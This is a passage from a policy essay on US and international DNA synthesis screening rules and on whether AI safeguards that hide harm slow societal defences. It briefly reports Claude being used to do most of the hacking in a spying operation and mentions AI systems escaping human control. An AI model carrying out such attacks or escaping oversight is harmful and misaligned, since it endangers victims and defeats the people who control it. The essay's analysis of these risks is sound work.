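OSTP missed the deadline of 3 August 2025. In September 2026 the government's page on the subject, ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, still carried a notice that an update would follow once the new version was ready. The White House published the replacement on 5 November 2026. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that campaigns for screening, points out in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* that this was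 15 months late.

The new policy is stronger than the old one. Under the 2024 framework, DNA companies largely vouched for their own screening, but now the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will set standards and test the screening systems, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. Suppliers must check customers' identities, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. New laboratory machines that make DNA must not run any job that an approved system has not cleared. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and stay ineligible for up to five years.

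Some of the delay may therefore have gone into writing a better rule. But the White House could have left the 2024 requirements in force while it wrote the new ones. Instead, researchers had no settled rule for 18 months, and the new policy takes full effect only in October 2027, a year after the stricter stage of the old framework would have. The harm from the delay was probably modest, since most large DNA companies were already screening orders.

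NIST may not get the money to carry out its duties, which are "subject to the availability of funding". Drew Endy of Stanford University called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but said NIST had a lot to do in a short time without knowing whether it would be funded, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of an article in *Science*.

### Congress, Britain and the European Union

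The White House can attach conditions to research grants, but covering people without federal grants probably requires a law. ARI's *Report Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025) asked Congress for clearer authority to regulate the whole market. About a quarter of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding. That figure may understate the gap, because someone planning an attack is unlikely to hold a federal grant. DNA companies that serve customers with and without federal funding may decide to screen everyone, though nothing requires them to.

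Members of Congress have proposed screening bills since July 2023. In January 2026, Republican Tom Cotton and Democrat Amy Klobuchar introduced the first bipartisan bill that would require screening across the private sector, according to *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026). The House has its own bill. Neither had passed by mid-November 2026, and NTI was already aiming for the next Congress.

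In December 2025, Congress passed a law that requires the director of national intelligence to make sure American spy agencies do not contract with Chinese suppliers when buying products made with synthetic DNA (PolicyRisk's *Title 50, §3334e–1*).

| Measure | Who it covers | Latest status |
|---|---|---|
| US national policy, November 2026 | Researchers with federal life sciences money | Full force in October 2027 |
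| US Senate bill, January 2026 | Private buyers and sellers too | Not passed |
| UK guidance, October 2024 | DNA companies and their customers | Voluntary |
| EU biotechnology act, proposed December 2025 | Every business selling or making synthetic DNA in the EU | Adoption expected in 2027 |
| New Zealand gene technology bill | Private companies | Stalled |

The last three rows come from Mehta and Hopkins's October 2026 survey. The European proposal is the toughest of the five as written, with fines of up to 5 percent of a company's annual global revenue. New Zealand's bill stalled in a dispute over genetically modified organisms, not over screening.

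American rules also influence companies abroad. The United States buys about 30 to 40 percent of the world's synthetic DNA, and foreign companies that want federally funded customers will have to screen. But only a small fraction of the more than 700 known providers worldwide publicly show that they screen (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026, *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening*). Others may screen without advertising it.

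### Whether the developers' warnings made a difference

Concern about AI clearly helped the push to screen DNA orders. In October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out, Representative Anna Eshoo wrote to the White House about biological risks from AI, and the following July she co-sponsored one of the first screening bills. The 2024 screening framework came from an executive order on AI. The Trump administration also supported screening in its AI Action Plan, as AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* notes.

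Any effect of the warnings that came with the stronger safeguards in 2025 is much harder to find, because federal activity did not visibly speed up after the companies said the danger was close. Mehta and Hopkins list three federal actions on screening between 2006 and 2018 and 18 from 2022 to early 2026. Only one of the 18, the Cotton–Klobuchar bill, came after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4. Trump signed his order 17 days before the release. The list is a rough guide, because it counts letters and press releases alongside orders, and developers had been discussing biological misuse in public well before 2025.

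Other political factors had at least as much influence. Mehta and Hopkins also credit COVID-19, intelligence reports about foreign weapons programmes and the unusual willingness of DNA companies to accept rules. Trump's 2025 order was part of a long dispute over gain-of-function research, in which scientists alter pathogens in ways that can make them more dangerous. In July 2026 the White House issued a related policy on risky research, which also deals with AI. Jay Bhattacharya, the director of the NIH, began his list of the policy's principles with research "too risky to pursue", according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026).

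Screening lost its first binding rule partly because the rule came from an executive order on AI that the next president disliked, but screening survived because people who cared little about AI wanted it for other reasons.

Besides issuing warnings, the developers pressed for legislation. In June 2026 the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, along with leaders of American DNA companies, signed an open letter for mandatory screening, according to FAI's announcement (2026). *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* states that "Congress should act this session". AI companies could easily support screening because they would not bear most of its cost, but they were not telling governments to rely on AI safeguards. The White House policy, already ten months overdue when the letter appeared, followed five months later. Congress,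 the letter's main audience, had still not passed a bill by mid-November.

If safeguards had made officials complacent, someone might have cited them as a reason to wait. Mehta and Hopkins name no official who did. They blame the delays on a gridlocked Congress, disputes over jurisdiction, and staff and budget cuts at the health department, which was also losing money for outbreak preparedness. The Stimson Center comes closest to the complacency argument when it warns that restricting access to AI models may draw money and attention away from defences, but it is writing about software. The lack of a quotation from an official is only weak evidence against complacency, because officials who feel reassured can give the issue lower priority without saying so.

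### Screening and the four tests

Screening passes the first two tests fairly easily. People had proposed it by 2004, and a federal board had recommended most of the current American approach by 2006. Free software exists, large companies already use screening systems, and the industry has asked for rules. The shortage of experts and NIST's uncertain budget are obstacles, but small ones for a government that spends billions on biological research.

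The record on the third test is mixed. Companies built much of the defence themselves. The US government took from 2006 to 2024 to make the screening of DNA orders a condition of research funding, then dropped the condition and brought it back, and it still does not cover private buyers.

Nobody can yet answer the fourth question, whether screening would have reduced the harm, because there has been no known harm to reduce. Kevin Esvelt of MIT expects the new policy to make misuse more difficult. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University agrees that screening is necessary but calls it one tool among many, and would put more money into vaccines and hospital preparedness. Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026) of Sentinel Bio, which funds work on screening, accept in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* that technical advances, including in AI, could make screening less robust than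 they had hoped. They aim to have more than 80 percent of providers screening by 2030. If AI weakens screening before then, one consequence of delay will be that screening became widespread only after the years when it would have been most useful.

The time since 2006 looks poorly used, but the evidence does not show that it was wasted. Officials may have responded slowly because they had stopped thinking about the danger or because they had weighed it and judged it small, and the length of the delay does not show which. Judging it small would not have been foolish, since nobody had carried out such an attack, the developers said only that one might be possible, and ordering DNA is just the first step in a difficult process.

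The White House's own deadline is a little more informative. The White House treated the matter as urgent by asking for a new rule in 90 days, so a low estimate of the risk is hard to accept as the only reason for taking 18 months. Staff cuts, the work of designing a better policy, and inattention could each explain the delay. Testimony from the people who missed the August 2025 deadline would help show the cause.

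## Whether safeguards that hide harm slow the building of defences

Mehta and Hopkins's history of DNA screening names no official who waited because AI safeguards seemed to be working. But safeguards could slow the building of defences without anyone deciding to wait, because people worry less about harm they cannot see. The argument has four steps:

1. Safeguards prevent harm that people would otherwise have seen.
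2. Visible harm drives spending on societal defences, such as patched software and DNA screening.
3. Safeguards therefore reduce that spending.
4. The dangerous capability later spreads anyway, in models without effective safeguards.

If all this is true, misuse eventually begins in a society that is less prepared than it would have been without safeguards.

The closest published version of this argument is in *Against Wake-Up Calls* by Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy. He expects good safeguards to stop amateurs, whose attacks would mostly be small. The first attack anyone notices might then come from a determined group with the resources to do great damage. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a related argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), that relying on limits on who can get powerful AI "directs attention away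 from more robust defenses".

### How the argument fits the historical cases

Protection can hide harm. The levees in New Orleans stopped the small floods that would have reminded people which land was dangerous. It is less clear how much harm AI safeguards have hidden. When GLM-5.3 made advanced hacking skills available without effective safeguards, nobody noticed attackers doing much with them in the first month. Safeguards also let some harm through. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) predicts that the most advanced AI will cause some incidents even when safeguards are in place.

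Visible harm often leads to spending on defences, as it did in South Korea after MERS. But organisations also spend without it, as companies did when they repaired their computers before the year 2000. Spending prompted by harm can be brief. Many Americans who buy flood insurance after a flood drop it within a few years. If an early AI disaster had the same effect, safeguards that prevented it would deprive society of only a brief rise in spending, because the defences would not have lasted.

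The evidence that safeguards reduce spending is the weakest part of the argument. The experiments on crowding out give this claim some support, but there are other good explanations for slow progress. *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (2026) relays the explanation that the benefits of stronger defences are spread so widely that each organisation invests too little. Organisations would still invest too little if everyone could see the harm. Lack of time is another explanation. The volunteers who maintain open-source software were short of time in 2026, and would have been even if they had seen more attacks.

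Spending also did not fall everywhere while safeguards were working. Companies' security budgets were growing in late 2026, according to a vendor's survey that Geller (2026) covered in *Companies spending more on cybersecurity but still struggling with AI oversight*. The survey does not show why, and the vendor has a commercial interest in the subject. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) notes that Britain's AI Security Institute has started a programme on societal resilience. The White House, however, kept trying to cut the main American agency for civilian cybersecurity.

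The claim that the capability spreads anyway is well supported for hacking, since an open-weight model roughly matched Claude Mythos after about five months. Toner explains that this keeps happening because the cost of matching any given level of ability falls quickly, even though the best AI model costs more to build every year. A task that needs a world-class computing centre can often run on a good gaming computer a couple of years later.

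### How much complacency would cancel a delay

Even if safeguards make people complacent, they also delay the harm, which gives people more time to prepare. A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how these two effects compare.

Suppose a full set of defences takes 36 months of work at the normal pace. Misuse begins in month 6 without safeguards and in month 18 with them. In either case, people finish the remaining work at the normal pace once misuse begins, and the harm each month is proportional to the work still undone.

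Without safeguards, 36 − 6 = 30 months of work remain when misuse begins. Monthly harm starts at 30 units and falls steadily to zero over those 30 months. On a graph this is a triangle, so the total is 30 × 30 ÷ 2 = 450 units. Total harm is proportional to the square of the number of months remaining when misuse begins, so halving that number cuts the harm to a quarter.

With safeguards, the gap depends on how fast people work during the first 18 months.

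| Situation | Work left when misuse begins | Total harm compared with no safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | 30 months | 100% |
| Safeguards, normal pace | 18 months | 36% |
| Safeguards, half pace | 27 months | 81% |
| Safeguards, one-third pace | 30 months | 100% |
| Safeguards, work stops | 36 months | 144% |

The delay does more harm than good only if complacency is severe. People working at half the normal pace for 18 months would still get more done than people working at the full pace for 6. In general, if misuse begins in month *t* without safeguards and *D* months later with them, the delay helps as long as people work at more than *t* ÷ (*t* + *D*) of the normal pace. Here that is 6 ÷ 18, or one third. This threshold doesn't depend on the total amount of work.

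A shorter delay leaves much less room for complacency. The restrictions on Mythos gained about five months. With *D* = 5 and everything else unchanged, the threshold rises to 6 ÷ 11, or about 55 percent of the normal pace. In the experiments on crowding out, the largest drop in support for the expensive policy was about two fifths. If work slowed by the same proportion, a 12-month delay would still cut total harm by more than a quarter, but a five-month delay would barely reduce it. Survey support is only a rough guide to how fast people work, so this comparison is merely suggestive.

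The delay could also backfire if the capability became more dangerous in the meantime. If defences are built at the normal pace, the delay cuts total harm to 36 percent of what it would have been, so the capability would have to become about 2.8 times as dangerous (1 ÷ 0.36) to cancel the gain. If they are built at half that pace, 1.23 times would be enough. AI is improving quickly, so an increase of that smaller size is easy to imagine.

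But these thresholds are too favourable to the argument against delay. They are calculated as if people without safeguards would face only the earlier, weaker capability, when stronger models would reach them too. At the normal pace, both groups have the same work left from month 18 onwards, so the delay's only effect is to remove a year of harm. Early misuse is an advantage only if it makes people work faster. If the first attacks doubled the pace, people without safeguards would finish in month 21 and people with them in month 27. A large jump in danger during those six months would then be a real disadvantage of the delay.

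The calculation assumes that a half-finished defence gives partial protection. This is reasonable for software, where each repair closes one hole, but a half-developed vaccine protects nobody. If defences were useless until complete, total harm would be proportional to the gap itself. Safeguards would then reduce the harm to 60 percent at the normal pace and 90 percent at half pace, but the threshold would still be one third.

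A delay can also let defenders work faster, as early access to Mythos did for Anthropic's partners. If they worked at one and a half times the normal pace, only 9 months of work would remain in month 18, and total harm would fall to 9 percent. Giving defenders early access may therefore matter more than lengthening the delay by a few months.

Much of the work of building defences is slow even without new complacency. In a survey by the EU's cybersecurity agency, 45 percent of IT service providers took more than three months to patch critical systems, as Zorz (2026) reported in *EU cyber scores look healthy*. A provider that slow could finish only one round of patching in the five months that Anthropic gained.

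### Delay, adaptation and resilience

Most people who have written about this want both to delay misuse and to prepare for it, but they disagree about how much to rely on the delay.

Toner opposes trying to contain a dangerous capability indefinitely. She imagines a world where making a nuclear bomb takes less and less uranium, until anyone with a large plot of land comes under suspicion because of the traces in the soil. As the cost of reaching a fixed level of AI ability fell, controls on it would have to spread in much the same way. She still thinks it is useful to keep new models private for months or years, because this lengthens the adaptation buffer.

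Better forecasting is her other way to lengthen it. If people know which dangerous ability is coming, they can start preparing before any model has it. In the calculation above, starting work 12 months earlier closes the gap as much as delaying misuse by 12 months does. Forecasting also hides no harm, so it avoids the problem of complacency.

Toner accepts that this may not be enough, because several new dangers could arrive at once or the buffer could be too short for the work required. She also limits her argument to people misusing AI and is much less confident that adaptation would help against AI systems that escape human control.

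Jamie Bernardi and colleagues, in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, describe what the work would involve. They divide adaptation into three kinds, which they illustrate with spear phishing, where a criminal writes an email tailored to one victim to get into a company's systems:

- **Avoidance** makes misuse harder or riskier to attempt. A company can stop publishing its employees' contact details.
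- **Defence** stops an attempt from succeeding. The company can train its staff to spot false emails, or let very few people see its most sensitive files.
- **Remedy** limits the damage after an attempt succeeds. The company can plant misleading documents among the real ones, so that stolen files are worth less.

They give several reasons not to rely on safeguards alone. Some developers release models without any, other people can remove them cheaply, and thieves may steal a model's files. But they also recommend releasing powerful models in stages to give society more time to adapt. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise treats societal resilience as an extra layer of protection for when safeguards fail.

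In *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi cites road safety as a past success. Road deaths began to fall around 1970 even though the number of vehicles kept growing, thanks partly to seat belts, speed limits and changing attitudes to drink-driving. The example is encouraging, but the response was slow. People had been dying on the roads for decades by the time complaints about car safety peaked in 1965. This fits the claim that visible harm drives spending, but such a slow response would be poorly suited to a technology that changes every few months.

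Narayanan and Kapoor are more sceptical of restrictions. They want governments to build resilience, meaning society's capacity to deal with harm wherever it comes from. They consider restrictions brittle because a single leak or a cheaper way to train models could end them. They made the case again in a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, arguing that open-weight models are so close behind that restrictions can gain "a few months" at most. They argue that the damage "when the dam eventually breaks" will be greater if governments rely on restrictions and neglect everything else.

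Kapoor and Narayanan's best historical evidence comes from software. For years, automated tools that anyone can download have been better than people at finding some kinds of flaw. Defenders made good use of these tools, partly because they knew their own systems better than attackers did. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the early internet was much less secure, when 15-year-olds could bring down major websites, and they think schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk now. They also accept that restricting the most advanced models might help in the short run.

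Their explanation for why governments neglect resilience differs from the argument about hidden harm. Resilience needs new laws, money and cooperation between many agencies, which the US government finds difficult. Restricting a few AI companies may need only an order from the president, and the cost falls mainly on the companies. A government might choose restrictions because they are easier, even if the harm were obvious. If that is the main problem, letting more harm through would not solve it.

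The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects much of this outlook. The forecasting group expects a profound jump in AI capabilities and disputes Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that advanced AI will spread slowly through society. If the group is right, there may be too little time to strengthen every hospital and power company, which would make each month of delay more valuable. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that some of their proposals, such as encouraging open models, could make a superintelligent AI harder to control.

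### Whether small early disasters would help

Some writers on AI safety forums take the argument about hidden harm further. They think AI disasters are inevitable if models keep improving faster than developers learn to control them. Earlier disasters would involve weaker models and so do less damage, and one or two might persuade the world to take the danger seriously. On this view, safeguards and delayed releases may only replace a small disaster now with a much larger one later.

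Small disasters sometimes prompt countries to build defences. South Korea's preparations after MERS probably saved many more people in 2020 than the outbreak had killed. But the response is often too small or doesn't last. Far too few shelters were built in what is now Bangladesh after the cyclones of 1960 and 1961, and Canada let its defences weaken after SARS.

The first objection is that even a small disaster kills people. Holly Elmore, who founded the campaign group PauseAI US, calls hoping for disasters "callous" in *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*. A developer that left out safeguards so that people would learn from the resulting harm would be choosing that harm, whereas South Korea did not choose its MERS outbreak. The developer would also have no way to ensure that the harm stayed small.

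Elmore also doubts that people would understand what had happened. She imagines an AI system that kills several thousand patients in intensive care. Hospitals report the deaths one by one, and blame power cuts or faulty software updates. By the time investigators find the real cause, most people have stopped paying attention. She expects a disaster to change minds only if people already know what such an event would mean and what to do about it. *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* adds that societies may no longer take in warnings as they once did, because their sources of information have worsened.

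This objection matters less for defences than for AI policy. Leicht complains that after an AI-assisted cyberattack, governments might tighten computer security and never ask how AI had helped. But a hospital can patch its software without knowing whether a person or a machine wrote the attack, so this would be the right response for anyone who wanted better computer security, even if it disappointed someone who wanted to slow AI development.

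People can also draw the wrong lesson. Leicht gives the example of the Maginot Line, the fortifications France built along its German border in the 1930s, which the German army went around in 1940. *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, cites the United States' response to the September 11 attacks, which was to overthrow the largely unrelated government of Iraq. In *Locked Down*, Leicht argues that governments seek control once a danger is visible enough. An AI disaster might therefore lead to more restrictions on AI models but do little to improve vaccines or software.

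The same website points out that COVID-19 did not lead to a ban on the riskiest virus research, even though many people suspected that a laboratory accident had caused the pandemic. That example is now somewhat weaker, because the White House issued a policy on risky research in July 2026, though this was more than six years after the pandemic began.

A disaster can also damage the capacity to respond to the next one. COVID-19 clearly showed how dangerous pandemics are, yet opposition to vaccines is now one reason for lower spending on vaccine research. A serious attack on hospitals or the power grid would take up the time of the people who would otherwise be strengthening them.

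Small disasters therefore look like a poor substitute for safeguards. They are certain to kill people but only sometimes lead to better defences, and the benefit is often temporary. The case for allowing them is weaker still if people can learn about the danger another way.

### Showing the danger without the harm

The most direct alternative is to publish tests of what AI models can do. The University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* describes how Anthropic published a 244-page report on Claude Mythos Preview while keeping the model from the public. Large companies began repairing their software without waiting for a disaster, and in June the US government ordered its civilian agencies to prioritise the riskiest flaws. This is the best recent evidence that visible harm is not always necessary to prompt defences.

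Warnings about biology had much less visible effect. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that its Deep Research system was "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, and Toner took this as a sign that the time to prepare had already begun. Yet federal work on DNA screening did not noticeably speed up after the developers' warnings that year.

One likely reason for the difference is that the Mythos results were specific. Anthropic could show a company a flaw in its own code, and the company's engineers could fix it. A general warning that a model might help someone make a weapon doesn't give officials a specific flaw to fix. Companies also risked losing their own money and customers if they ignored a flaw, whereas DNA screening protects everyone a little. The best tests would therefore examine the defences as well as the model. Kapoor and Narayanan suggest asking trusted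 experts to try to make dangerous compounds with AI's help, to see where existing controls fail.

Even a convincing test does not guarantee action. Hurricane Pam and Crimson Contagion were realistic exercises that exposed serious weaknesses, but officials had not fixed most of them when the real disasters came. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* expresses the hope that a good enough demonstration could persuade politicians and the public. However, a demonstration helps most when someone has the money and authority to act on it.

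Developers can also publish accounts of the misuse attempts they stop. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that it had disrupted a spying operation in which Claude did most of the hacking. The company prevented only part of the harm, but its report described what the attackers had managed to do. The research on near misses suggests that such a description is more likely to prompt precautions than a count of blocked requests.

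Leicht doubts that reports like this have much political effect, because near misses rarely make national headlines. He may be right about the public, but a report can still be useful to a bank's security staff, who don't need a headline to change their systems. Nobody appears to have measured whether organisations that read these reports improve their defences, although a survey to find out would be fairly cheap.

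The dispute over Y2K was about missing evidence as well as poor communication, so *Trust is gone AI safety needs individuals* is too optimistic in calling the preparedness paradox "almost always a communication issue". Developers who want credit for preventing harm, or who want others to keep preparing for it, need to record at the time what their safeguards prevented.

A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires developers of the most powerful models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency office, usually within 15 days. However, most of the law's definition of these incidents covers harm that has already happened. A developer that stops a dangerous attempt will often have nothing to report, so the law may miss the harm that safeguards hide. The office's yearly summaries are due to begin in 2027, so it is too early to judge their effect.

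In *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) propose that developers quickly tell their governments when AI-driven research produces a dangerous new capability, including in models that only the company's own staff can use. This would start the warning period before anyone had misused the model. But a confidential report would inform only officials, who would still have to persuade a legislature to spend money on a danger that voters had not heard about.

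Another way to keep up the pressure to build defences is to set conditions for ending the delay. Clymer and colleagues recommend caution with AI that can rapidly improve itself until someone has shown that society can withstand catastrophic attacks. This makes the purpose of the delay clear, but without a deadline the delay could continue for years while few defences were built. The approach would also fail if another developer released a similar model first.

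A series of dated targets would work better. Suppose a developer expects to hold back a capability for about a year. It could agree with governments and software companies on how many serious flaws they should have repaired after three, six and nine months, and publish the results. If repairs had fallen to a third of the planned pace by month three, everyone would know early that they were wasting the delay. Outsiders could also check progress against the targets instead of waiting for an attack to find out whether the defences were ready.

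The software industry's 90-day rule already works somewhat like this. The public cannot see the danger before the deadline, but the deadline keeps pressure on the software's maker to repair the flaw. A target that officials set for themselves is much weaker. The White House, for example, missed its own deadline for new DNA screening rules.
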